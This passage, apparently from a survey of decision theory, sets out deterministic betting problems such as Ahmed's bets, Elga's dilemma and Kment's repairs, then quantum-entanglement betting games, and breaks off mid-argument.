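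When the laws are deterministic and A doesn't actually happen, the transition has to contain a small violation of the actual laws, which Lewis calls a miracle. For example, a neuron might fire in Suzie's brain even though the laws and the past rule out its firing. The claim is only that, if she had acted differently, the regularities that are in fact laws would have had an exception. It doesn't imply that she could break a law of nature in the way she could break a window.

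Ahmed uses this account to restate Suzie's choice. Consider the possible situations that a follower of CDT takes into account. For Bet 1, P is false in those where the actual laws hold and true in those where something breaks them. For Bet 2, it is the other way round. We can therefore relabel the columns:

| | The laws hold | Something breaks the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

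Taking Bet 1 now looks like betting against the laws of nature, which Suzie is certain will hold. Bet 1 also no longer dominates, since it is worse in the first column. A causal theorist who accepts Lewis's account can object that the new columns are unsuitable because whether the laws hold depends on which bet Suzie takes. This objection is awkward, because the causal theorist also believes that nobody can influence the laws.

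Ahmed thinks followers of CDT consult the wrong evidence. Suppose an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95 percent of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal. Likewise, Ahmed thinks Suzie should ignore how each bet does in nearby possible worlds and look at how it does in the actual one. The analogy is imperfect because Nadal and Federer both play in the match, whereas Suzie takes only one of the bets in the actual world and has to imagine taking the other to compare them.

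### Betting on the Laws

The second bet is about the laws themselves and doesn't involve a proposition about the distant past. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe it as a choice facing a scientist who is about to publish a paper on a deterministic system of laws, L. Her arguments and experiments strongly support L, and she is almost certain that it is true. She has only the conclusion left to write, and she can either endorse L or deny it. She cares only about telling the truth.

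| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

She should obviously endorse L. If her probability for L is 0.99 and we use that figure for both acts, endorsing is worth 0.99 and denying is worth 0.01. CDT combined with Lewis's account gives a different answer. It values each act by how likely that act would be to make her right, and on Lewis's account, if L is true, L would have had an exception had she chosen differently.

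Suppose she is undecided and thinks she is as likely to endorse L as to deny it. Suppose also that if L is false, it would have been false whatever she did. She then has three possibilities to consider:

| What is in fact the case | Probability | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will endorse it | 0.495 | Right | Right, because L would be false |
| L is true and she will deny it | 0.495 | Wrong, because L would be false | Wrong |
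| L is false | 0.01 | Wrong | Right |

Endorsing is worth 0.495 and denying is worth 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505, so she should deny L.

This doesn't depend on her being undecided. Denying L is always worth more than endorsing it, by exactly her probability that L is false. If she becomes sure that she will endorse L, endorsing it is worth 0.99, but she should think that denying it would certainly make her right. Williamson and Sandgren explain that in every situation where she would be right to endorse L, she would also be right to deny it. If she endorses L and it is true, denying it would have required a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial would have been right. If she denies L but would have been right to endorse it, then the past and L together entail that she endorses it. She doesn't, so L must already be false, and her denial is right.

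So this version of CDT never favours endorsing a deterministic theory, however strong the evidence for it. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines a colleague asking the scientist why she denied L when she believes it. The scientist would have to reply that she expects her answer to be false but had no better option, since L would have been false if she had endorsed it, and this reply is unlikely to satisfy the colleague.

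She can get the same bad advice without Lewis's account if she follows Schwarz and divides the possibilities by the past alone. Suppose the past and L together entail that she will deny L. If she endorses L anyway, L is false and she is certain to be wrong, while denying L gives her a small chance of being right. Now suppose the past and L entail that she will endorse L. If she denies L anyway, L is false and she is certain to be right, while endorsing L leaves a small chance of being wrong. Denying L is better in both cases, and she can't affect which case she is in.

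Schwarz thinks this case is the real challenge to CDT, and shares Ahmed's intuition that the agent should endorse L. It is harder to dismiss than the bet on the past, because a two-boxer already has an argument for taking Bet 1, but almost nobody adopts CDT expecting it to imply that they should deny what they firmly believe.

A theory that instead holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary would have the scientist endorse L, but Schwarz constructs a mirror image of her problem. Suppose God has told her that the early universe, combined with L, entails that she will lower her hand. She can lower her hand to affirm this proposition or raise it to deny it. If L is true, then with the laws held fixed, the past would have been different if she had raised her hand. The proposition would then have been false and her denial right. The theory therefore tells her to deny what God has just told her.

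### Elga's dilemma

These examples test only some ways of supposing an act. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that no way gets both the past and the laws right, provided that getting the past right means treating bets on it like Newcomb's problem.

The proof covers any theory on which a person works out the value of an act by supposing that she performs it, adjusting her probabilities accordingly, and averaging the value of the outcomes using the adjusted probabilities. These need only obey the usual rules of probability and give the act itself a probability of 1. EDT qualifies because conditioning on an act is one way of supposing it. The standard versions of CDT also qualify, as would any version with a new account of what would have happened otherwise.

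The chooser faces two problems with the same probabilities, and in both she either raises her hand or keeps it down. In the first, raising it endorses L and keeping it down denies L. She thinks L is probably true. Like the scientist, she gets 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood.

The second problem is Newcomb on the Past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with L, entails that the agent raises her hand. The truth of H is worth M to her, but she also has a slight preference, worth T, for keeping her hand down.

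| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with H corresponding to the box being full and raising her hand corresponding to taking only that box. Keeping her hand down is better by T in both columns, and she can't affect what happened in 1900. The usual argument for taking both boxes therefore implies that she should keep her hand down.

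Now write down the probabilities that a theory assigns on each supposition:

| | H and L | H but not L | L but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Suppose she keeps it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros mark combinations that can't occur. If H and L are both true, they entail that she raises her hand, so she can't keep it down. If L is true and she raises her hand, then the past and L entailed that she would, so H must be true.

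1. In the first problem, raising her hand is worth *a* and keeping it down is worth *d* + *f*. For the theory to recommend endorsing L, *a* must be greater than *d* + *f*.
2. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(*a* + *b*) and keeping it down is worth M*d* + T. For the theory to recommend keeping it down, *a* + *b* − *d* must be less than T/M.
3. The argument for keeping it down works however small T is compared with M. So *a* + *b* − *d* can't be above zero, and *a* can be at most *d* − *b*.
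4. Steps 1 and 3 together imply that *d* + *f* is less than *d* − *b*, and hence that *f* + *b* is less than zero. Probabilities can't be negative, so no theory of this kind can give both recommendations.

Informally, to take both boxes, she must not treat raising her hand as making H more likely. But if she keeps her hand down and H is still true, L must be false. So any probability H has on the supposition that she keeps her hand down counts against L, and denying L starts to look like a good bet.

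To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that L has a probability of 0.99, that she is undecided about her hand, and that if L is false, H has a probability of 0.5 whatever she does.

| What she does with the supposition | Chance of being right about L: hand up, hand down | Chance of H: hand up, hand down |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the act (EDT) | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.995, 0.005 |
| Holds the past fixed | 0.495, 0.505 | 0.5, 0.5 |
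| Holds the laws fixed | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.995, 0.005 |

If she conditions on the act or holds the laws fixed, she endorses L but takes one box. If she holds the past fixed, she takes both boxes but bets against L.

Elga gives a second, shorter proof that she can't solve the problem by holding both the past and the laws fixed. If supposing an act changes neither the probability of H nor the probability of L, then *a* + *b* = *d* and *a* = *e*. The second row of the table sums to 1, so 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, and *a*, which is now her probability for L, can be at most one half. Anyone who thinks L more likely than not therefore has to let her choice make a difference to the past or the laws, at least in her calculations.

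Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds it hard to give up any part of this. Causal theorists can reject one of the two recommendations or stop using the same method of supposition for both problems. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco instead denies that a person would assign the same probabilities in both.

### Slight influence compared with entailment

In the cosmology case, each theory makes a prediction about what the chooser will do on its own, without facts about the past, so her choice is evidence about the theory. In the bet on the laws, L entails her choice only in combination with facts about the past, and she doesn't know enough of those facts to tell which choice L predicts. Fusco therefore separates the chooser's uncertainty about whether L is true from her uncertainty about what L predicts she will do. In Kment's version, her choice is not evidence about L.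 The scientist who endorses L isn't managing the news, and her case gives a causal theorist no reason to reject EDT's advice.

The chooser in the cosmology case can also keep her money without running into the scientist's problem. The influence on her is slight, so she could have chosen differently without any violation of the laws. She also cares about how many universes there are, which a stray neuron in her brain presumably wouldn't change. The scientist cares whether L holds without exception, so a single small miracle is enough to make the scientist's wrong answer right.

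Suppose, though, that the influence in the cosmology case were as strong as possible, so that everyone gave under a single universe and kept their money under a multiverse. She would then be certain to end up with 19 if she gave and 0 if she kept her money. Keeping would still be 1 unit better under each theory, so on the causal view she should still keep her money. Her position would be much like Suzie's, and the causal view would look much less attractive than it does with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

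Ahmed also weakens the link in Suzie's case by describing laws that leave some room for chance. Suzie should be 80 percent confident that a past state Q obtained if she takes the second of two new bets, and only 20 percent confident if she takes the first. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Under CDT, the first is $2 better whether or not Q is true. Under EDT, the first is worth 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20, while the second is worth $0.20. Ahmed offers this case as a reply to causal theorists who reject determinism. It shows that CDT and EDT disagree even without determinism, but nobody is certain to lose, and a two-boxer has little reason to find the result more troubling than Newcomb's problem.

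The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is stronger against Suzie than against the chooser who keeps her money, because it no longer requires pooling people from two cosmologies. Many people in a single world can face the bet on the past, each with a version of P about her own choice. Everyone who takes Bet 2 gains $1, and everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1. A causal theorist can still reply that each loser would have lost $10 by switching, but she can't object that the comparison relies on people who don't exist.

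Deterministic cases can also be a problem for evidentialists. Schwarz imagines someone with strong independent evidence both for L and for the claim that the early universe and L together entail that she will lower her hand. She must say whether she accepts both claims, by lowering her hand for yes or raising it for no. If both are true, she will lower her hand. So if she raises it, at least one of them is false and her "no" is certain to be right, whereas a "yes" would only very probably be right. EDT and every other theory that Elga's proof covers therefore recommend that she say no, even though she has excellent reason to believe the two claims together. Schwarz thinks she should say yes. An evidentialist can at least reply that everyone who says no here tells the truth, whereas everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar.

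## How causal decision theorists answer the deterministic bets

Many causal decision theorists agree with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2 and that the scientist should endorse L, the deterministic laws she is almost certain are true. But orthodox CDT recommends Bet 1, which is $9 better whether or not P is true. Combined with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, it also recommends denying L. Their replies change different parts of the theory, and most are meant to preserve the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

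### Whether Suzie has a choice

One reply is that Suzie has no real options, so CDT cannot give her bad advice. Sobel argued in 1988 that someone facing an infallible predictor cannot consistently think that both acts are open to her. The same reasoning applies to anyone who knows that the past and the laws of nature determine what she does.

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that this argument would mean no one in a deterministic world ever has a choice, even about whether to carry an umbrella. Ahmed himself answers that decision theory should cover the decisions people actually face, whether or not those decisions are free in the incompatibilist's sense.

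In James Joyce's more careful version, it matters how a person frames her problem. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella need only consider whether it will rain, and both acts are compatible with rain. But Suzie's payoff depends on what the past and the laws entail, so each possibility she considers allows only one bet. According to Joyce, she is working out what she will do rather than deciding what to do.

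Sandgren and Williamson reply with an example in which two people, Barbara and Ian, face the same pair of bets. Each is practically certain which past state obtained, and in both cases that state entails taking the first bet. The first bet loses $100 in the state Barbara believes obtained and wins $200 in the one Ian believes obtained. The second bet pays nothing in either state. It seems obvious that Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first, but Joyce's view doesn't recommend a bet to either of them.

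Joyce advises people who are unsure about determinism to consider only the possibilities in which L is false. Bet 1 is still $9 better in those possibilities, so Joyce recommends it. Kment tests this advice on someone who is nearly certain of determinism. She can bet on determinism, which wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or against it, which loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If she ignores the possibility that determinism is true, she should bet against it to win the $1. By the same reasoning, the scientist should deny L, so Joyce's advice gives a bad answer on the bet it seemed least likely to get wrong.

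### Leaving out outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson accept that Suzie has a choice but argue that some possible outcomes should not influence it. They imagine Simone, who is 99 percent confident of a claim about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 when the claim is true and loses $10 when it is false. She also knows that the claim, together with the laws, entails that she won't bet. Under CDT, betting is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or about $9,900. But if she bets, the claim is false, so she loses $10.

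It may well be true that Simone would win a car if she bet. Sandgren and Williamson think she should disregard this, because she knows that winning would require a violation of the laws. Their *selective causal decision theory* generalises Lewis's theory in three steps:

1. For each act, leave out the states in which she knows that the act would break the laws.
2. Raise the probabilities of the remaining states in proportion, so that they add up to 1.
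3. Calculate the act's expected value from those states.

For Bet 1, Suzie leaves out the state in which P is true, so the bet is worth −$1. For Bet 2, she leaves out the state in which P is false, so the bet is worth $1. She therefore takes Bet 2, although Bet 1 is better in every column of the original table. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know which combinations of choice and prediction the laws forbid, even if she believes in determinism, so she leaves out no states and takes both boxes.

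Selective CDT can also handle problems in which determinism removes some options but not all of them. Suppose a player has three acts, and exactly one of three hypotheses is true, each of which rules out a different act. The first act pays $100, but only under the hypothesis that rules it out. The second and third each pay $10 whenever they are possible. Orthodox CDT recommends the first act if the hypothesis that rules it out is probable enough. Selective CDT values the first act at $0 and the others at $10 each. Joyce can't say that this player has no choice, because two acts remain possible under every hypothesis.

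Ahmed argues that a theory which ignores these outcomes no longer deserves to be called causal, because a causal theorist has to consider what would happen if a person acted otherwise, even when they certainly won't. Sandgren and Williamson answer that causal reasoning belongs in the calculation of expected value, and that a causal theorist may first use known facts about the actual world to decide which outcomes to include. They exclude an outcome because it would break the laws, not because the act is evidence against it.

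In another argument, Ahmed treats a predictor who is 99 percent reliable as a lottery, with a 99 percent chance of a predictor who is certain to be right and a 1 percent chance of one who is certain to be wrong. If we leave out the impossible outcomes for each predictor, the theory recommends taking one box after all. Sandgren and Williamson reply that their calculation has to use Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and "the predictor is right" isn't one. This seems a good answer, because once the prediction has been made, whether it is right depends on what the player does.

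Selective CDT doesn't help the scientist, however. She doesn't know whether L permits her to endorse it or to deny it, so she has no outcomes to leave out.

### Keeping the laws fixed

To help the scientist, Williamson and Sandgren reject the assumption that L would have been false if she had chosen differently. They offer two ways to keep the laws fixed.

The first uses impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be. If the past and L entail that the scientist endorses L, then she can deny L with the same past and laws only in an impossible world. When she supposes that she denies L, she considers such a world, where L is still true and her denial is wrong. The world should contain as few impossibilities as it can, since otherwise she might have to consider one in which she both endorses L and denies it.

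The second way is to be more precise about what she is endorsing. She cares whether L is true of the actual world. If she had chosen differently, L might have had an exception, but it would still be true that L holds in *this* world. With either repair, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

Allowing impossible worlds is also a way to avoid the conclusion of Elga's proof. The proof gives zero probability to some combinations, such as L and H both being true while the agent keeps her hand down. Someone who allows impossible worlds can give those combinations positive probability when she supposes an act, and so hold both the past and the laws fixed. If L has a probability of 0.99 and H a probability of 0.5, they keep those probabilities whichever act she supposes. She then endorses L in Elga's first problem and takes the equivalent of both boxes in the second.

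Ahmed argued that every causal theory must at least permit denying L, because an act is permissible if it turns out at least as well as the alternative in every pair of worlds that agree about all the particular facts the choice doesn't affect. Denying L passes this test among possible worlds. It fails once we add impossible worlds, because in some of them the chooser denies L and is wrong despite having the same past as in a world where she endorses L and is right.

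Keeping the laws fixed doesn't help Suzie, because Bet 1 is still $9 better. It can also create a new problem for the scientist. Suppose a physicist discovers that L entails that the scientist won't endorse L. If she endorses it anyway, L is false and she is wrong. But with the laws fixed, endorsing still has a value of 0.99 under ordinary CDT. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine this repair with selective CDT, which leaves out the outcome in which she endorses L and is right. Endorsing then has a value of 0, so she should deny L.

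The combined theory gives the verdicts most people want on both bets and in Newcomb's problem. Kment objects that it does so through two unrelated changes, and offers a case it still gets wrong. Someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 40 percent chance of heads. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws entail that Suzie keeps her hand down, and she is certain of determinism. Raising her hand wins her $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins her $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is certainly false, so she wins only on heads. If she keeps it down, P is certainly true, so she wins on tails. She should keep it down, because that gives her a 60 percent chance of winning instead of 40 percent.

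Each act could lawfully win or lose, so on Kment's calculation selective CDT excludes nothing. If *p* is the probability of P, then for Suzie raising her hand is worth 0.4 + 0.6*p* and keeping it down is worth 0.6*p*, so the combined theory recommends raising it. This is a serious objection. Suzie is relying on an impossible way of winning, just as she did with Bet 1, but the theory no longer excludes it because she could also win lawfully.

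### Letting context decide what stays fixed

All these repairs assume that there is a single rule for working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. McNamara rejects that assumption in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. For example, someone might say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the conversation is about modern weapons or the weapons Caesar had.

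McNamara proposes that when we suppose an act, we hold fixed the answer to whatever question is important in the context, provided the act doesn't causally influence that answer. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so the player takes both boxes. In the scientist's case, the question is whether L is true, so she endorses L.

Suzie's bet raises two questions. Suppose she is 99 percent confident in L instead of certain, and let P be a claim about the past alone. If P and L are both true, she takes Bet 2, and if P is false and L is true, she takes Bet 1. She could ask only whether P is true. If she thinks the two answers equally likely, Bet 1 is worth $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth −$4.50. Or she could ask whether L is true and, if it isn't, whether P is. The payoffs are then:

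| | L is true | L is false, P is true | L is false, P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | +$1 | −$10 |

With probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, Bet 1 is worth about −$0.95 and Bet 2 about $0.95.

McNamara accepts that the two questions conflict and develops a version of CDT for contexts that leave open what to hold fixed, which is meant to recommend Bet 2. The approach identifies a difference between Suzie's problem and Newcomb's, since a player can't hold fixed whether the predictor is right, while Suzie can hold fixed whether L is true. But the same question about L arises in Elga's problem about the state of the world in 1900, and there it favours the equivalent of one-boxing. A causal theorist who wants to two-box in that problem needs a reason, other than the desired answer, to hold the past fixed there but not in Suzie's case.

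### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment thinks that CDT misunderstands why causes matter to a chooser. Suppose that pressing a button would improve the world, but Mary will press another button later with the same result if you don't press yours. Pressing yours would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press it unless you care who gets the credit. On Kment's view, causal knowledge matters because it tells a chooser which facts her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. She should accept these facts and never evaluate an act by imagining that one of them is different.

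If those facts rule out an act, no outcome is consistent with both the facts and Suzie's performing it. Kment therefore proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts permit it. If they permit Bet 1, then P is false and the bet is worth −$1. If they permit Bet 2, then P is true and the bet is worth $1. The rule also gives the right answer in the coin case.

Suppose that L has a probability of 0.99, that the scientist is undecided, and that both acts are possible if L is false. The probability that L is true and permits her to endorse it is 0.495, so endorsing is worth 0.495 / 0.505, or about 0.98. Denying is worth 0.01 / 0.505, or about 0.02, so she endorses L.

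The rule can also recommend betting against laws that are probably true. Kment describes three blackboards, exactly one of which has a true message:

| Probability | Message |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | L is true, and L and the past entail that you deny L |
| 10 percent | L is true, and L and the past entail that you endorse L |
| 30 percent | L is false, and you could do either |

L has a probability of 0.7. But endorsing L is possible only under the second and third messages, where L has a probability of 1/4. Denying L is possible only under the first and third, where "L is false" has a probability of 1/3. So the rule recommends denying L. Ahmed had proposed that when two bets have the same payoffs and depend on facts you can't affect, you should bet on the more probable one. Kment replies that Suzie's situation already refutes that principle, since a claim about the past can be probable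 yet certain to be false if you bet on it.

Newcomb's problem shows how far this theory departs from CDT. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent reliable and the player thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine it, the values are $990,000 and $11,000, as under EDT. If she is unsure, the rule averages the two kinds of evaluation. With these numbers, and if she is evenly undecided, a probability of determinism of only about 0.2 percent makes taking one box better, which few two-boxers could accept.

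What she should do also changes abruptly between near-certain influence and determinism. She should take both boxes if the past gives one of her acts a 99.99 percent chance without entailing it, but only one box if the past entails the act. Kment answers that her probability for the million, on the assumption that the act is possible, changes just as abruptly. That explains the jump, but it won't reassure someone who doubts that she should assume this.

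### Letting act credences change

Fusco keeps CDT's formula and questions how much Elga's proof establishes. The proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both endorsing L and taking the equivalent of both boxes. But a person's credences about what she will do change as she deliberates, and they may change differently in the two problems.

Suppose you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay and $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. You start out 75 percent confident that you will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As you settle on staying, you become more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, you again start out 75 percent confident that you will stay, but a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to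 stay, and you can collect another $5 by going. Going gets you $5 more whatever she predicted, so you become sure that you will go, and you end up acting on different probabilities than in the first problem.

Fusco treats the laws as a predictor of this kind, so the agent learns more about what L predicts as she decides. The agent can become confident that L predicts a raised hand in Elga's first problem and a lowered one in his second.

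Fusco answers that if the chooser faces both problems at once, adding the payoffs together produces a new problem. Suppose she gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down, as in Newcomb's problem, and a further prize for betting correctly on L. If the prize is $100, keeping her hand down is still better in every state. If it is $2,000, neither act dominates the other, and a causal theorist can accept either recommendation.

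The weak point is that Fusco grants Elga's verdict on the laws without deriving it. An agent who holds the past fixed still denies L, whatever her act credences are, and one who holds the laws fixed still takes the equivalent of one box. Changing act credences can't replace an account of what to hold fixed, and Fusco deliberately says little about that. Changing act credences doesn't help Suzie either, because Bet 1 is $9 better at every act credence.

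### Knowing how a bet will turn out

Suzie knows that Bet 1 will lose if she takes it. Gallow argues that foreknowledge, which is knowledge caused by future events themselves (through an honest oracle, for instance), creates no new problems for CDT.

Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle tells you that it will land tails. Some versions of CDT value the bet at $25 and recommend taking it, because the coin has a 50 percent chance of heads whatever you do. Gallow argues that these versions have the wrong account of supposition. Your bet doesn't influence the coin, so when you suppose that you bet, you should hold fixed both the coin's chance of landing heads and how it will actually land. The bet is then worth −$50, and you should refuse it.

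In a second example, Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and coal for the other. An oracle says that the gift you will put a sticker on contains the toy. Under EDT, you should put the sticker on your own gift. Under CDT, it makes no difference where you put it, and Gallow accepts this, because the sticker can't change what Santa left.

Gallow's principle is that if your choice has no causal influence on a fact, that fact would have been the same whatever you did. Applied to Ahmed's bets, the principle would hold both P and L fixed, so Suzie would take Bet 1 and the scientist would endorse L. Elga's proof implies that this is impossible with ordinary probabilities over possible worlds, so the principle would need something like Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds.

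The foreknown coin is also an easier case than Suzie's. The coin lands tails whether or not you bet, while Suzie loses a dollar only if she takes Bet 1. Gallow recommends considering what a better-informed friend would say. The friend's advice to take Bet 1 would never make Suzie any money. If the friend knows that P is true, Suzie won't follow the advice, and if the friend knows that P is false, she will follow it and lose a dollar.

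### Theories that only make a choice more likely

The table compares the verdicts on both bets, on Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, and on the original cosmology case, where each theory only makes giving more or less likely.

| | Suzie | Scientist | Newcomb's problem | Cosmology case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox CDT with the past fixed | Bet 1 | Deny L | Both boxes | Keep |
| Joyce, if unsure of determinism | Bet 1 | Deny L | Both boxes | Keep |
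| Selective CDT alone | Bet 2 | Deny L | Both boxes | Keep |
| Past and laws both fixed | Bet 1 | Endorse L | Both boxes | Keep |
| Williamson and Sandgren, combined theory | Bet 2 | Endorse L | Both boxes | Keep |
| McNamara | Bet 2 | Endorse L | Both boxes | Keep |
| Kment | Bet 2 | Endorse L | One box if determined, both if not | Give if determined, keep if not |
| Fusco | Bet 1 | Endorse L, if she holds the laws fixed | Both boxes | Keep |

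Most of the repairs change CDT's advice only when an act would be impossible, so they don't change its advice about slight influence. A chooser who has a 40 percent chance of giving if she lives in a multiverse can still give if she does live in one. These repairs therefore give an evidentialist who thought she should give her money away no new reason to change her mind.

Selective CDT is harder to apply when the influence is very strong but not deterministic. If everyone gave under a single universe and kept their money under a multiverse, selective CDT would value giving at 19 and keeping at 0, so the chooser should give. If only 99 percent of people behaved this way, her act would be almost as strong evidence about the universe, but both acts would be possible under either theory. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle what to do when a past state gives an act a 99 percent chance. They do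 discuss someone who is 99 percent confident that an outcome would break the laws, and they consider three rules plausible: she leaves the outcome out only if she is certain it would break them, only if her confidence passes some threshold, or only if she knows it would.

Kment's theory is the only one here that can change the answer when the influence is slight. The figures of 0.6 and 0.4 might describe real chances or reflect ignorance of the details of a deterministic world. If the chooser is certain that they describe real chances, giving is worth 9 and keeping 10, as under CDT. If she is certain of determinism, giving is worth 11 and keeping 8, as under EDT. Provided her opinion about determinism doesn't depend on which cosmology is true, she should give her money away if she thinks determinism is more than 40 percent likely.

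## Quantum experiments and theories that link settings to hidden causes

Most of the disputed choices discussed so far require an imaginary predictor, or a bookmaker who can work out what the laws entail. Some philosophers argue that EDT and CDT also disagree about some bets on ordinary quantum experiments. One proposed explanation of those experiments resembles the cosmology case, because it links particles and the people who measure them through shared causes in the distant past.

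### Entanglement and Bell's theorem

Two particles are entangled when quantum mechanics can describe them fully only as a pair. Measurements on them can then be correlated even when the particles are far apart. In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. The obvious way to complete it is to suppose that the particles carry the measurement results with them, like a pair of gloves posted in separate parcels. Physicists call such unseen properties *hidden variables*. In 1964, John Bell proved that, under some natural assumptions, no such theory can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

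Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, explains the proof with marbles. Alice and Charlie, on opposite sides of the world, each have a sealed box containing a red marble and a green one. Each marble has +1 or −1 printed on it. Pressing a red or green button releases the marble of that colour and destroys the other. Call the numbers on Alice's red and green marbles *a*₁ and *a*₂, and those on Charlie's *b*₁ and *b*₂, and let

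F = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ − *a*₂*b*₂ = *a*₁(*b*₁ + *b*₂) + *a*₂(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

If Charlie's two numbers are the same, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2, and if they differ, the reverse is true. So F is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs of boxes can't be more than 2.

Nobody can measure F for a single pair, because each press destroys a marble. Alice and Charlie have to open many pairs, sort them by which buttons they pressed, and average each of the four products separately. If we replace the marbles with entangled photons and the buttons with detector settings, quantum mechanics allows a total of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Many experiments have found totals above 2, so at least one of the assumptions behind the limit of 2 must be false.

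One assumption is *local causality*, meaning that, given the hidden variables and her own setting, Alice's result does not depend on Charlie's setting or result. *Extending Bell's Theorem* (2026) divides this into parameter independence (from Charlie's setting) and outcome independence (from his result).

The other assumption is *statistical independence*, meaning that the settings are uncorrelated with the hidden variables. Without it, the pairs that Alice and Charlie open with two red buttons might differ systematically from the pairs they open with two green ones, and the four averages could add up to as much as 4. *On the polemic assessment of what Bell did* (2025) uses Bayes' theorem to show that if the settings are no evidence about the hidden variables, then the hidden variables are no evidence about the settings. If the assumption fails, each is evidence about the other, as the theory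 and the choice are in the cosmology case.

### Cavalcanti's game

Cavalcanti recasts the marbles example as a game show. Alice can leave with $1,000 or play. If she plays, she and Charlie each open a long row of boxes. She wins $1,000,000 if F exceeds 2.8, and almost everyone who plays wins. The host explains that a single source made all the boxes, somehow knew which buttons people would press, and printed the numbers accordingly.

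An evidentialist would play. Alice follows CDT and reasons that the numbers are already on the marbles, so she should use the same probabilities for them whichever buttons she considers pressing. She is in effect assuming statistical independence, so she expects F to be at most 2 and takes the $1,000. Like a two-boxer, she accepts that people who choose differently usually end up richer.

A laboratory could run this game with entangled photons. According to Cavalcanti, what Alice should do under CDT would then depend on what she thinks explains the correlations:

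| Explanation | What links the two ends | Highest F she should expect under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Superdeterminism | A common cause of the settings and the particles | 2 |
| Acausal correlation | No cause at all | 2 |
| Nonlocal causation | An influence across the distance | 2.83 |
| Retrocausality | The settings influence the particles' earlier properties | 2.83 |

Cavalcanti doesn't think Alice can dismiss the first explanation entirely, because it is consistent with the limits that relativity places on causes. If her credence in explanations of the first kind is *e*, she should expect an F of at most 2*e* + 2.83(1 − *e*). This is always below 2.83, so the host can set the winning score between her expected maximum and 2.83. Cavalcanti concludes that Alice will then decline to play, and that no amount of evidence will change her mind, since all the explanations predict the same results.

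This last step has a gap. Alice wins if F passes the winning score, so she should consider the probability of passing it, not the average F she expects. If her credence in superdeterminism is 1 percent and she rejects acausal correlation, then even under CDT she should be about 99 percent confident of passing any score safely below 2.83. Playing is then worth about $990,000, so she should play. The host can repair the argument by instead offering Alice $995,000 to leave. She should then leave under CDT, whereas an evidentialist who is practically certain to win should play.

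### Two devices with three settings

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, give one person control of both ends of the experiment. They think Cavalcanti's calculation is wrong because it treats Charlie's choices as Alice's actions. To Alice, Charlie's choices are part of the state of the world, and even under CDT she can treat them as evidence about the marbles.

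In their game, each of two devices has a switch with three settings and displays "yes" or "no". The devices always display the same answer when their settings match, and do so 25 percent of the time when the settings differ. Each device displays "yes" half the time. Entangled particles can produce exactly these results.

The simpler of two bets costs *z* dollars and pays $1 if the devices agree when their switches are on the same setting. The devices always agree in that case, so a person should buy the bet at any price below $1. Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal theorist who sees no causal connection behind the agreement can't completely rule out a disagreement, so she will refuse the bet if the price is close enough to $1.

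Schwarz, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, reports that Ahmed's book relies more on another bet. The player chooses two different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3) and bets on whether the answers will match:

| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on "same" | $2 | $0 |
| Bet on "different" | $0 | $1 |

Given the 25 percent figure, betting on "same" is worth $0.50 and betting on "different" is worth $0.75, whichever settings she picks. Ahmed argues that CDT nevertheless endorses some bet on "same":

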